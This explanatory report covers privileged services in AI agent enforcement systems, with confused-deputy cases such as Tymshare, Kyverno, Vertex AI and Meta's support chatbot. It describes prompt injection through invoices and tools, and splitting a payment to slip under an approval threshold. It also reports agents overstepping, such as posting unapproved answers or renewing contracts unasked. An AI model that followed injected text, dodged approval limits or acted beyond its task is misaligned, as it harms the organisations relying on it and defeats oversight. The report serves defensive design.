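# Privileged Components in AI Enforcement Systems: How Trusted Services Misuse Authority and How That Authority Is Limited

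## What is an enforcement architecture, and which of its parts hold special access?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as opening a file, sending an email or calling a payment service, and ordinary software carries them out. Organisations that let agents act on real systems often surround them with services that decide which proposed actions to allow, carry out the allowed ones and record what happened. Together these services form an enforcement architecture. They need access that the agent and often its user lack, such as bank credentials, unredacted documents or the power to refuse an action. A service with such access is a privileged component, and it can do harm with that access even if nobody has broken into it. Component abuse is any use of the access for something other than its purpose, whatever the cause.

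Most of the underlying ideas date from the 1970s, when computer scientists worked out how people with different rights could share one machine. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, describes the present work on agents as applying those principles, unchanged, to a new setting.

### An invoice, from inbox to payment

A clerk in an accounts department tells an agent to deal with newly arrived supplier invoices. The agent reads one from vendor A, for $4,200 and due on Friday, and asks to have it paid. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) follows a nearly identical invoice through its own design, but its agent emails the invoice to an approver instead of paying it.

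The agent runtime is the program that runs the language model, keeps its working memory and passes on its tool calls. It receives the clerk's instruction and the tools' results, and outputs proposed actions. Ma and Schmid treat it as potentially hostile because an invoice can contain an attacker's instructions, which the model may follow (prompt injection).

For that reason the runtime cannot open the invoice itself. It sends a request to the gateway, the service that the agent's requests and data must pass through. The gateway fetches the document, puts the raw version in a protected data store and returns a reference ID, INV_42, with a short summary of the vendor, amount and due date. Fixed rules, rather than a language model, produce the summary. They cut long text at 512 characters and replace account numbers, email addresses and web links with tokens, so the agent can plan the payment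 without holding vendor A's bank details.

The agent now proposes to pay INV_42. The gateway adds the facts that the runtime shouldn't be trusted to supply, such as the user and session behind the request, and writes the whole request, including the payee and amount, in a fixed format. The policy engine checks this request against the company's rules and returns a decision that applies only to that request. If the rules require a person to approve any payment above $1,000, an approval service shows the payee and amount to the finance manager and returns a confirmation.

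The executor holds the bank credentials, and no other component can call the bank. It receives the request, the decision and the confirmation, and checks that they match, are recent and have not been used before. It looks up the account details behind INV_42 and pays only after these checks pass. If a check fails, the runtime gets a standard refusal with a reason code and perhaps a hint, such as saving a draft, but none of the protected contents. Tying an approval to the exact content of one request is called request binding. Ma and Schmid tried four attacks on a payment: raising $100 to $10,000, redirecting the money, forging an authorisation and reusing an old one. The executor blocked all four and let the legitimate payment through. Because the designers chose the attacks themselves, the test shows little more than that the mechanism works as intended.

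The last part of the chain is the ledger, an append-only record. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) builds and measures a system in which the ledger receives an entry for every decision and every execution, and an independent auditor reads it on a schedule and reports unresolved items.

A policy author, who may be a person or a team, writes the rules for all of them. In the invoice example, access is divided as follows.

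| Component | Can read | Can change | Can approve | Can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent runtime | Instructions, summaries, reference IDs | Its own plans and memory | Nothing | Its own work |
| Gateway and data store | Every raw document, every request | What the agent sees; the wording of each request | Nothing | Any read or request |
| Policy engine | Every complete request | Nothing outside itself | Any request within the rules | Any request |
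| Approval service and approver | Requests that need consent | What the approver sees | Payments above $1,000 | The same payments |
| Executor | Approvals; bank details behind a reference | The balance of the bank account | Nothing; it checks approvals | Any payment |
| Ledger and auditor | Proposals, decisions, executions | The record, by adding to it | Nothing | All actions, if the system refuses to act without a record |
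| Policy author | The rules, usually the ledger | The rules | Whole classes of future requests | Whole classes of future requests |

Only the executor can move money directly, but other components also have authority over payments. Authority means everything a component can bring about, directly or by getting other components to act. Permission is narrower. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, defines it as a particular form of allowed access, such as permission to read. The policy engine has no permission at the bank, but its approval triggers the executor, so paying vendor A is within its authority. The gateway doesn't approve payments, but it writes the request that every later component relies on. If it filled in the wrong payee, the policy engine and the executor would check that wrong payee and pass it.

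In Saltzer and Schroeder's example, finding out whether a user called O'Hara could access file X means checking O'Hara's own access, then whether O'Hara may change the file's access rules, then whether O'Hara may change who may change those rules, and so on. For the invoice, the same checks lead to the policy author, who never sees vendor A's document but can allow or block every invoice like it.

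The components in the table are roles, and one program may fill several. In *A Reference Architecture for Integrating Agentic AI into Enterprise Software*, Yu, Rabhi and colleagues (2026) have one part of the system decide to request an action and another authorise and execute it. They add that this separation creates a security boundary only if the credentials, privileges and failure domains (the sets of things that fail together) are also separate. If a policy engine and an executor run in one process under one account, an attacker who compromises one has compromised both. Several systems can also share one role. In Tallam's architecture, one component makes the decision, and the company's existing controls over networks, identities, devices and data enforce it.

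### Why the agent cannot keep the rules itself

A simpler arrangement would put the rule in the agent's instructions, telling it to ask before doing anything dangerous. Jing tested this with three language models from different families, instructing each to require explicit approval for dangerous actions. Each model then judged 150 cases, five times each. The models let the operation through in 349 of 447 readable decisions on dangerous operations (78.1%). When a case disguised the operation, for instance by writing the path to a protected file in an unusual form, 94.7% of attempts succeeded. One model treated the words "please execute this" as approval and permitted every dangerous operation. The other two demanded confirmation even for legitimate deletions inside the workspace.

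Jing works alone and wrote the cases, and a benchmark of this size may give an inaccurate estimate of how often a particular model would fail in a particular company. The variation between runs is harder to dismiss, because repeated runs of the same case agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time even with the models' randomness set as low as possible. A payment rule gives a company little protection if it holds on one run and fails on the next for the same invoice.

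A rule that the agent can rewrite is no better. If the $1,000 threshold were in a file the agent could edit, an agent under an attacker's influence could raise it to $1,000,000. Jing therefore keeps the policy engine, the policy file and the ledger outside the area the agent can write to. Digests (short fingerprints) of the engine and the policy are also stored outside that area, so that any later change to either can be detected.

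The agent must also be unable to bypass the rule. If the runtime held the bank credentials, it could call the bank directly even after the policy engine refused. Ma and Schmid make this objection to defences that inspect only the arguments of a tool call. Some tools take no arguments, so these defences have nothing to inspect, even though the call still has an effect.

So someone other than the agent has to hold the credentials and the rules. This solves the problem with the agent, but the executor and the policy author now have that access, which raises the question of what requirements they must meet.

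### The reference monitor

The standard answer comes from a panel working for the United States Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) treats the main threat as a malicious user who has legitimate access and can run programs on the machine. An agent under an attacker's influence is in much the same position, because it already has access to the system and can try different actions.

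The panel proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt a program makes to use data, a device or another program. It compares each attempt with a list of what that user or program may do. The list can be written as a matrix, with the active parties in rows, the things they act on in columns and the permitted operations in the cells. In the invoice example, the cell in the agent's row and the bank's column is empty, which means the agent may not perform any operation on the bank. Anderson sets three requirements for this mechanism.

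- It must always be invoked. If some programs escape the check, they count as part of the security apparatus and must meet the other two requirements themselves.
- It must be tamper-proof. If someone can alter the check, its results are worthless.
- It must be small enough for analysis and tests whose completeness somebody can assure. Otherwise nobody can know that the check works in every case, and there is no basis for certifying the system.

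Anderson applied these requirements to GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time. The hardware confined a user's program to its own area of memory. But the program had to call the operating system's supervisor for input and output, and most of the supervisor ran with the confinement suspended, so the check was not always invoked. Even if the supervisor itself counts as the check, it and its supporting software came to 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. Several penetration exercises had also succeeded against it, so it was not tamper-proof.

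Suppose a nightly script in the accounts department pays the company's standing orders with the executor's bank credentials and never consults the policy engine. By Anderson's reasoning about exempt programs, the script is part of the security apparatus and needs the same scrutiny as the executor, even though it isn't on the diagram. It belongs to what was later called the trusted computing base, the set of components that must work correctly for the security guarantees to hold.

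Ma and Schmid list the gateway, the data store, the policy engine and the executor as trusted components. Their guarantees also assume that every route to an external effect runs through the executor, that someone has correctly marked which data need protection, that clocks do not drift far and that the record of used approvals survives a crash. Anderson's scheme assumed, among other things, that users were reliably identified and that the hardware worked. *A Contract-Centered Architecture for Scalable and Manageable Agentic Runtimes* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the three requirements for agents, and its argument for soundness also depends on stated assumptions about trust.

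"Trusted" here means relied upon. A component belongs to the trusted computing base if its failure would break a guarantee, whether or not anyone has shown it to be reliable. Jing's trusted layer was small, with 1,635 lines of code and 17 policy rules, yet the benchmark exposed four defects that design review had missed. An early version of the policy engine verified only the description of an action, so an agent could obtain approval, swap the file and have the new contents run. A later version let an agent reuse an approval. Another defect made the system stricter than intended, so it did not show up in the overall scores.

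Small size makes a component easier to examine, then, and somebody still has to do the examining. Attack exercises cannot settle the matter on their own. Anderson pointed out that when a team of hired attackers fails to break into a system, all one can conclude is that the system's security is unknown. (No known team had failed at that time.)

### Least privilege, separation of duties and the other principles

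If a trusted component can be wrong, it matters how much access it holds. Saltzer and Schroeder's tutorial gives eight design principles for protection that security engineers still use. One of them, least privilege, is that a component should hold only the access its current task needs. Their reasons are that an accident does less damage, privileged programs interact less, and there are fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse. For example, an executor that pays supplier invoices needs a credential for paying registered suppliers from one account, not the company's full banking login.

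Separation of privilege is the principle that a lock with two keys is more secure than a lock with one. When different people or programs hold the keys, as with a bank's safe-deposit box, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open the lock. Separation of duties applies the same idea to a whole procedure, so that no single party controls every step of a sensitive operation. Jing, who traces the practice to accounting, states it more narrowly as the rule that nobody should both propose and approve an action. In the invoice example, the agent proposes the payment, the policy engine and the finance manager approve it, and the executor pays.

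Two more of the principles cover the same ground as Anderson's requirements. Economy of mechanism means keeping protection simple and small, and complete mediation means checking every access to every object. Under fail-safe defaults, access requires explicit permission, so an executor that receives no response from the policy engine does not make the payment. Under open design, protection depends on keys that people can guard rather than on keeping the mechanism secret. Least common mechanism means minimising the machinery that all users share and depend on, which is difficult with any central gateway. Psychological acceptability means making controls easy enough that users routinely apply them correctly, though a finance manager may not do so on the fortieth confirmation of the day. Saltzer and Schroeder also mention two principles from physical security that they thought fitted computers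 only imperfectly. One is to compare the resources needed to defeat a mechanism with those the attacker has. The other is to reliably record any compromise that the system cannot prevent, which is the purpose of the ledger.

In *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, Smith (2012) judged that least privilege and separation of privilege had become staples in practice, while simplicity and complete mediation had failed to thrive. A reference monitor depends on both simplicity and complete mediation.

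Even least privilege is easy to lose, because most software runs on ambient authority. A program with ambient authority names an object and an operation, and the system checks only the program's identity before allowing the action. An executor that is logged in to the bank as the finance department and pays whatever invoice number it receives works this way. Such a program cannot specify whose rights it is using for a given request. It can therefore become a confused deputy, a privileged program that a less privileged party leads into using its authority on that party's behalf. The classic alternative is a capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket proving that whoever presents it may use the object named on it.

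*Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) covers current agents in which a background gateway program loads code, mediates tool calls, schedules tasks and keeps state between sessions, which is far more than the gateway in the invoice example does. The skills and plugins that extend such an agent inherit its full privilege as soon as they load, so an add-on for formatting dates could make payments if the agent can.

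### Three routes to harm

A component may be misdirected, meaning that it works as its builders intended but for the wrong party. For example, a thief might insert a line into Vendor A's invoice giving a new bank account. The agent proposes payment to that account, the rules allow supplier payments of this size, the finance manager approves it after seeing a familiar name and the right amount, and the executor pays the thief. Every check passes without anyone breaking into the system. Ma and Schmid state that their design does not guarantee that an action within the policy is the one the user meant.

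A component can also cause harm without any outsider's involvement, by misusing access it legitimately holds through error, overreach or the choices of the people who run it. For example, the executor might lose its connection to the bank, try again and pay vendor A twice. An administrator might read the company's legal bills in the gateway's data store out of curiosity. The policy engine might use an outdated list of suppliers and block a genuine payment until after Friday.

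Finally, an attacker may take over a component, with a stolen password or through a software flaw, and use everything it holds. An enforcement architecture's guarantees usually no longer apply once this happens. Ma and Schmid say that theirs do not hold if the gateway or the executor is compromised.

The three cases need different remedies. Better defences against intruders would not have prevented the payment to the thief, because nobody broke in, and checking each approval against its request would not stop the administrator from reading the legal bills. Limits on access help in all three cases because they reduce the blast radius, which is everything a component could read, change or stop if it acted wrongly. An executor whose credential works only for registered suppliers cannot pay anyone else, whether the cause is a forged invoice, a bug or a break-in. This holds only if the bank enforces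 the restriction, because an attacker who takes over the executor can remove any restriction that the executor applies to itself.

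## How does a trusted service come to act for the wrong party?

A privileged component acts for the wrong party when it uses its own access on a target that someone else chose. The executor that paid a thief because of a doctored invoice did this. Programmers knew about this fault long before language models existed, and its best-known example involves only a few files on a shared computer.

### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

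In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells what he calls a nearly true story about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers to many customers at once. A compiler is a program that turns a programmer's text into something a machine can run.

1. The compiler was in a system directory called SYSX. Tymshare had altered it to collect statistics on how customers used the programming language, and it wrote them to a file in SYSX named STAT.
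2. To make this possible, Tymshare gave the compiler a licence to write files in its own directory. The licence covered all of SYSX, although the compiler needed only STAT.
3. The compiler also let each customer name a file to receive optional debugging output.
4. The company's billing records were in SYSX too, in a file named BILL. A customer learned the name and gave it as the place for the debugging output.
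5. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL for writing. The operating system checked the compiler's rights, found the licence and agreed.
6. The debugging output replaced the billing records.

Hardy could not find a faulty line of code. The part of the compiler that wrote debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it, and became wrong when somebody later added the licence. To notice the problem, that person would have had to examine every place where the compiler wrote a file. The compiler could not just reject suspicious names, because customers had good reasons to send output to other directories and some people had legitimate access to SYSX itself. Banning the name BILL would have left the other sensitive files exposed.

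The customer chose the target file, but the compiler supplied the authority to write to it. The compiler had authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the licence. It was supposed to use the customer's authority for debugging output and the licence for statistics, but it had no way to indicate to the operating system which one applied to a given file. GNU's *confused deputy*, a short glossary entry, describes the general problem in terms of designation (saying which thing one means) and authorization (having the right to use it). The fault can arise whenever a system handles them separately.

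Working through the possible rules for Hardy's three kinds of file shows that the operating system could not have solved the problem simply by checking a different party's rights.

| The system opens a file if... | Customer's own file, for debugging output | BILL, for debugging output | STAT, for statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| the customer or the compiler has the right (Tymshare's rule) | Opens | Opens, wrongly | Opens |
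| the customer has the right | Opens | Refuses | Refuses, wrongly |
| both have the right | Refuses, wrongly | Refuses | Refuses, wrongly |
| whoever chose the file has the right | Opens | Refuses | Opens |

Requiring both rights would block every file, because the licence covers only SYSX and the customer's rights cover only files elsewhere. The last rule gives the correct answer each time, but it requires knowing who chose the file, and the operating system did not have that information. Tymshare therefore added a command that let the compiler specify whose authority it was using. This solved the problem for the compiler, but other programs soon needed more than two authorities, and some kinds of authority had nothing to do with files. When Hardy last wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

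### Kyverno, a policy engine that looked things up for others

Kyverno is a policy engine for Kubernetes, a system that runs software across a group of machines called a cluster. Kubernetes divides a cluster into namespaces so that several teams can share it without reaching each other's data. When someone tries to create or change something in the cluster, Kyverno checks the request against policies. Some policies apply to the whole cluster. Others apply to a single namespace, and that namespace's administrators can usually write them. Kyverno is not specific to AI agents, but it does the same job as the policy engine in the invoice example.

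A policy sometimes depends on a fact stored elsewhere in the cluster. Kyverno lets the policy specify what to look up, then fetches it under Kyverno's own account. OSV's *CVE-2026-22039* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, records that Kyverno did not confine these lookups to the policy's own namespace. Anyone allowed to write a policy for one namespace could therefore make Kyverno read data from other namespaces, write data, and even create policies for the whole cluster. The administrator of one team's namespace could thus set rules for every team.

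This case closely matches Hardy's. The local administrator corresponds to the customer, the address in the policy to the file name, and Kyverno's account to the licence. Kubernetes checked whether Kyverno had permission to read the data, which it did.

OSV rates the flaw's severity at 9.9 out of 10. The original record, MITRE's *Kyverno Cross-Namespace Privilege Escalation via Policy apiCall* (2026), gives it a 10, although it rates the flaw's features identically and the standard formula yields 9.9. These scores describe how bad an attack could be, and a given installation may be in less danger. Nirmata, whose engineers helped find and fix the flaw, says in its *Kyverno Security Advisory* (2026) that a default installation of Kyverno cannot read the store where Kubernetes keeps passwords and keys. But operators often grant Kyverno more permissions, and each one expanded what a local administrator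 could reach. Nirmata knew of no real attacks when it published the advisory on 27 January, though the MITRE record notes that a proof of concept existed.

Versions 1.15.3 and 1.16.3 fix this by stopping a namespace's policies from looking up anything outside that namespace. Operators who could not upgrade could remove the default permission that let namespace administrators write policies.

The January repair added a check to one lookup feature, but in April the same fault turned up in Kyverno's feature for loading configuration data, which also took the name of a namespace from the policy. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-41068* (2026), this feature did not check the name at all, so a local administrator could still read other teams' configuration. The severity was 7.7, lower because the flaw allowed reading but no changes, and version 1.17.2 fixed it. Another April entry, GitLab's *GHSA-fmqp-4wfc-w3v7*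 (2026), describes a further flaw in the original lookup feature as a "classic Confused Deputy problem". GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Kyverno/Kyverno package* lists several more flaws from 2026 that let a policy direct Kyverno's web requests, in some cases causing Kyverno to send its own credentials to an outside server.

Hardy predicted this kind of trouble for anyone who tries to fix the compiler by protecting one file name at a time. As long as Kyverno acts under one powerful account, every feature that accepts a target from a policy needs its own check, and developers have to remember to add one with each new feature.

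### Service agents in Google's Vertex AI

Vertex AI is the part of Google Cloud where customers build and run AI agents. It reaches a customer's data through service agents, which are accounts that Google creates and manages so that its services can work on the customer's behalf. These accounts are not AI agents, despite their name. They often have permissions across the customer's whole project. Two security companies published findings about service agents in early 2026 under almost the same title, so the findings are easy to confuse.

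XM Cyber's *Double Agent* (Shparaga and Hasson, 2026) showed two ways that a user with few rights could exploit a service agent's authority in Vertex AI. In the first, a user allowed to update a deployed AI agent could put new code into one of its tools, and Vertex AI would run that code with a service agent's authority. The user could then read the AI agent's conversations, its stored memories and files in the project's storage. The second involved Ray on Vertex AI, which spreads a computation over several machines. A user whose role permitted only viewing could open a session with full control of the main machine, and from it use a service agent that could read and write stored files and database tables. A limit on that service agent's credential blocked changes to the project's access rights.

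Shparaga and Hasson call both routes confused deputy attacks. The term fits a little loosely, because Hardy's customer only named a file, whereas these users supplied code or took control of a machine. As in Hardy's case, though, the service did not compare the user's authority with its own. Vertex AI checked that the user could update the agent or view the cluster, then gave the user access to far greater authority than they already had.

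Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested how far a hostile or compromised AI agent could reach with the default settings. For *Double Agents*, which The Hacker News (2026) covered in March, the researchers deployed their own agent with a tool that exposed the service agent's credentials. Those credentials could be used to read every file in the customer's cloud storage and download restricted software from Google's own repositories. The credential's settings also listed Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive, but the service agent lacked the separate permissions needed to access them. Google assured the researchers that other controls prevented the service agent from altering the software that Google runs in production.

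The two problems have different remedies. A company can close the routes XM Cyber described by taking the relevant permissions away from people who don't need them. The problem Unit 42 described would remain even if only trusted staff had access to the agent, because a trusted employee may install a ready-made agent from elsewhere without knowing what its tools do. By default, an agent that only needs to convert currencies could read every file the company has stored.

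Shparaga and Hasson say that Google responded to their findings by telling them the services were "working as intended" and passing the report to its product team to decide whether to change anything. Google did more in response to Unit 42. It revised its documentation to explain which accounts Vertex AI uses, recommended that customers replace the default service agent with an account they choose that has only the permissions the agent needs, and changed the deployment procedure that Unit 42 had used. Both descriptions of Google's response come from companies that sell cloud security products, but they are specific and do not contradict each other.

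"Working as intended" may well have been accurate. Tymshare's compiler and operating system were also working as intended when the billing records disappeared. The phrase means only that a component followed its design, and a confused deputy can misuse its authority while doing so. New guidance helps customers who act on it, while everyone else keeps the default.

### When the deputy is a language model

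Companies can recreate the problem with Hardy's compiler by giving an AI assistant an account with broad access. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) describes a hypothetical assistant that serves a company's developers and can read all of its source code. A developer asks for the contents of a project they have no right to see, and the assistant fetches the code. This requires no software flaw and no cunning on the developer's part.

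Outsiders used Meta's support assistant to take over Instagram accounts whose passwords they had no power to reset themselves. The assistant could email a password reset link to people locked out of their accounts. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to the attorney general of Nebraska, describes how the outsiders asked for a reset and gave their own email address, and the system sent the link there without checking that the address belonged to the account. They could then set a new password and log in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login).

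The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected, a breach date of 17 April and a discovery date of 31 May. Meta counted 37 users in Nebraska but said this was an upper bound, since some of them may have reset their own passwords. The targets included the accounts of the Obama-era White House and the cosmetics chain Sephora, according to bzh.life (2026), a Ukrainian site relaying a report in The Guardian.

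Sources differ on what went wrong. Meta wrote that the tool "functioned as intended" and blamed a bug in separate code that should have compared the addresses. Security researchers told the press that attackers simply asked the chatbot to change the email address on an account and then requested a new password, as summarised in Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers*. A researcher at the security company Sophos, cited by bzh.life, classed the attack as prompt injection.

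Meta knows its own code best, but it also has a reason to protect the reputation of its AI product. By its account, a model that resisted all manipulation would not have stopped the attacks, because the tool was built to handle requests for reset links. Even if the attackers did manipulate the model, ordinary software that compared the addresses would have kept the link from being sent. Meta shut the tool down the day it discovered the attacks, cancelled the outstanding links and promised to fix the comparison before restoring the tool.

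Language models make confused deputies more likely because of how they take in text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compares this with an older attack. In SQL injection, text that somebody types into a web form becomes part of a database command. Developers can prevent this by sending the command and the typed text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. A language model has no such separation. It receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of a retrieved document as one sequence of text fragments, called tokens, and predicts what comes next. An NCSC official quoted in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* said that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". The NCSC calls such a model an "inherently confusable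 deputy".

As a result, far more people can direct the deputy. Tymshare's compiler took a file name only from the customer who ran it, but an agent may follow instructions from anyone whose words it reads, including a supplier who sends an invoice or a stranger who writes a web page.

Tymshare's repair also becomes harder to apply. The compiler's programmers knew at every line whether a file name had come from the customer or from their own code, so the compiler could declare the right authority once it had a command to do so. A model keeps no dependable record of whose words led it to choose a target. If an agent had to state whose authority it was using, injected text could influence that statement too. The Record, reporting NCSC's warning, notes that the traditional remedies for confused deputies do not apply to language models.

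Goel tested the problem on a small scale with an agent running on GPT-5.1, a model from OpenAI. Without defences, the agent followed instructions planted in a project's files in nine runs out of ten. In all ten runs of another scenario, it reached secrets that its environment exposed to any command it ran. Goel designed the scenarios to bring out these faults, so the rates are weak evidence of how often agents fail in ordinary use. They also do not show how much more often language models become confused deputies than ordinary programs do. The case that language models are more prone to this rests on how they process text, and NCSC's reasoning on that point is strong. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, NCSC advises reducing both the likelihood and the impact of an attack, and avoiding language models where a system cannot tolerate the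 remaining risk.

### What capabilities prevent, and what they leave

Hardy thought the proper remedy was to stop using names to identify files. In a system built on capabilities (the unforgeable tickets that Saltzer and Schroeder described), the compiler would hold a capability for STAT and nothing else in SYSX. A customer who wanted debugging output would hand over a capability for the file that should receive it. Each capability both identifies a file and proves the right to write to it, so a customer who knows BILL's name but has no capability for it cannot make the compiler write there. This gives the results in the last row of the table without the operating system having to work out who chose which file.

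Under the same approach, each Kyverno policy would have to come with capabilities for the data it looks up. A local administrator could not provide a capability for another team's data. The approach would also have prevented the April flaw, a missing check on names, because the feature would not accept names. These protections are a strong argument against ambient authority.

There is less evidence from practice. Hardy, senior architect at the company behind KeyKOS, an operating system built on capabilities, reported that such systems were usually smaller than their conventional equivalents and performed excellently, but he gave no measurements. He also warned that adding capabilities to a conventional system can combine the disadvantages of both. Anyone building an enforcement architecture today faces that difficulty, because the banks, storage services and mail servers it must work with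 mostly recognise accounts rather than capabilities.

Even a system built entirely on capabilities leaves some openings. GNU's entry claims only that capabilities "help". Fission's *Confused Deputy*, a post on a developers' forum, mentions an edge case involving rights amplification, where combining capabilities gives a program more authority than they give it separately. Its writer was unsure whether this could produce a confused deputy, and the answer seems to depend on the exact rules for combining them.

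The Meta case suggests a more ordinary weakness in capability systems, which is that somebody has to issue the capabilities and may issue them to the wrong party. A password reset link works much like a capability, since whoever holds it can take control of the account. Meta's links were genuine, but the system sent them to the wrong people. Account recovery is especially exposed to this error because a locked-out user has lost what would prove their right to the account. The service must judge the request by other evidence, such as the address on file, and a capability system would have to do the same before issuing a capability.

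The deputy can also choose the wrong capability from those it properly holds. If the compiler's programmers confused its two capabilities, debugging output might overwrite STAT, which would be a nuisance but would leave BILL safe. A language model is much easier to lead into such a mistake, and it may hold more valuable capabilities. Suppose the accounts department's agent has one capability for reading the company's legal bills, which the finance manager asked it to summarise, and another for sending email to vendor A. Vendor A hides a line in its invoice asking for the legal bills, and the agent sends them. Vendor A had no capability for the bills and only needed to influence an agent that did. Both of the agent's capabilities are valid, so the system has no grounds for refusing either.

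Capabilities stop a caller from naming a target beyond the caller's own rights, but they do not stop a caller from persuading the deputy to choose that target itself. Protection against such persuasion depends on limiting how many capabilities the deputy holds at one time. An agent that holds only the capabilities for vendor A's invoice while working on that invoice cannot send legal bills, even if a caller persuades it to try.

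## How can a service misuse access that is properly its own?

Even without a deceiving caller or an intruder, a privileged component may load a faulty file, do more than its task requires, or take a series of permitted steps that add up to something nobody approved. The people who run it may also use its access for their own purposes. Permission checks do little to prevent any of this, because the component has the permissions it uses.

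### One oversized file at Cloudflare

Cloudflare runs a network that stands between many websites and their visitors. Its proxy is a program that applies each website owner's security rules to requests before sending them on. The proxy serves as a gateway, though not in a system for AI agents. One part of it, Bot Management, uses a machine-learning model to score how likely a request is to come from a person rather than a program, and website owners can block traffic based on that score.

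That part brought down much of the network on 18 November 2025. Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed account the same day, with times in UTC.

1. At 11:05, engineers changed the permissions on a group of databases. Some queries there ran under a shared system account, and Cloudflare wanted them to run under the account of whoever made them, so that it could set limits for each user. As part of this work, the change let users see the descriptions of some underlying tables.
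2. Every five minutes, a program queried these databases to build a "feature file", which lists the traits that the bot model looks at in a request. The query named a table without saying which database it was in. After the change it found the table in two places and returned duplicate entries.
3. The file normally listed about 60 features and now listed more than 200. (Cloudflare also describes it as having doubled in size, which would not take it that far.)
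4. The system sent the new file to every machine in the network, as it did with every version.
5. The proxy had reserved memory for at most 200 features. When the file exceeded the limit, the proxy's code produced an error that its programmers had made no provision for, and the program crashed.
6. From about 11:20, visitors to customers' websites saw error pages.

The permission change was an improvement by the standards of least privilege, since it was a step away from a shared account, but the query had worked until then. Tymshare's compiler had failed in the same way after somebody changed its permissions without checking the code that relied on the old ones.

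The fault was hard to diagnose because it came and went. Engineers were updating the databases gradually, so at first each new file could be good or bad depending on whether the database that produced it had been updated, and the network kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare's staff suspected an attack, especially when the company's status page, which runs on outside equipment, happened to fail at the same time. At 14:24 they stopped distributing new files, and by 14:30 an earlier version had restored most traffic. The remaining services recovered by 17:06.

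The bot model contributes one score to the proxy's decisions. But it ran inside the program that carried the traffic, so when the scoring failed, the traffic that depended on it failed too. Anderson's requirement that a check must always be invoked creates this risk. When a mandatory checkpoint breaks, it doesn't just affect the people who chose to use it, as an optional tool would, but stops every request behind it, because the designers have deliberately closed all the other routes.

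The damage spread to services that relied on the proxy, including Access, which companies use to control who can log in to their internal applications. Most users could not log in, although people with sessions already open could continue. No failed login let anyone through to an application, so Access still kept out unauthorized people. Most customers also could not log in to Cloudflare's control panel, because its login page used another affected service.

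Some customers were still on an older version of the proxy, which did not crash. It gave every request a bot score of zero, so websites with rules against bots turned away large numbers of real visitors. These false denials are harder to spot than a crash, because a blocked visitor looks much like a correctly blocked bot.

An outage at a checkpoint also gives people a reason to go around it. Cloudflare first eased the outage at about 13:05 by letting two internal services bypass the current proxy. The next day, Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for Cloudflare's customers, including which emergency routing changes they had made, who had approved them and whether the workarounds had become permanent. A forgotten workaround would leave a route that bypasses the check.

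Checkpoints that use a language model to judge each action have another weakness. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that one hostile document can stall such a checkpoint and hold up every agent that shares it.

### Permitted steps that nobody approved as a whole

A component can also cause harm when every part of the system works. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, describes an agent that processes invoices and notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. The agent tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The rules may allow both the vendor and the amount. But renewing means signing a contract, which has legal consequences, and the company asked the agent only to process invoices.

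OpenAI compares how an employee, a conventional program and an agent would handle a renewal. The employee would recognise it as a new commitment and refer it to someone senior. The program would stop because its rules do not cover renewals. The agent could decide that the renewal helps with its task and go ahead. The example is hypothetical and comes from a company that sells agents, so it explains how this can happen but not how often.

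In the accounts department, the policy engine would correctly find that the rules allow the payment. Request binding would not stop it, because nobody altered the request after approval. The system would have no step for considering whether the company wanted another year of the subscription.

Limits on single actions have a similar gap. Suppose the $4,200 invoice from vendor A needs the finance manager's consent, but the manager is away and payment is due on Friday. The agent could propose paying the full amount in five payments of $840. Each is below the $1,000 threshold, so none needs the manager's consent. The agent might do this without bad intent, just to meet the deadline. A limit on the total paid to each vendor would prevent this if the policy author had anticipated payment splitting.

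Policy authors cannot anticipate every combination of tools, because the number of combinations grows quickly. An agent with 20 tools has 190 possible pairs and 1,140 sets of three, before counting the order of use. OpenAI advises companies to review tools in combination as well as singly. It gives the example of an agent that can both access sensitive data and send messages outside the company, and so could leak the data even if each tool is acceptable alone.

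The same guide proposes a measure that does not require listing every combination. The "maximum completed effect" is the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before another independent decision is required. If nothing limits the accounts agent's total payments, its maximum is higher than the $1,000 threshold, because it can keep making payments of that size until the account is empty or somebody notices.

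The timing of the independent decision also matters. OpenAI describes an agent that reads customers' cases and drafts replies, which a person must approve before they go out. This limits what the agent can send, but by then the agent has already read the sensitive records and may be able to disclose them through another permitted route.

### Meta's internal agent

Agents have also overstepped their tasks in practice. In March 2026 The Information reported, based on internal messages and an incident report, that what it called a rogue AI agent had triggered a major security alert at Meta. An employee had posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse it. The agent analysed the question, then posted an answer on the forum without the engineer's approval.

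The agent took no further part in the incident. Its answer contained bad advice, which a second employee followed. As a result, unauthorised staff had access for nearly two hours to systems holding sensitive company and user data, according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating.

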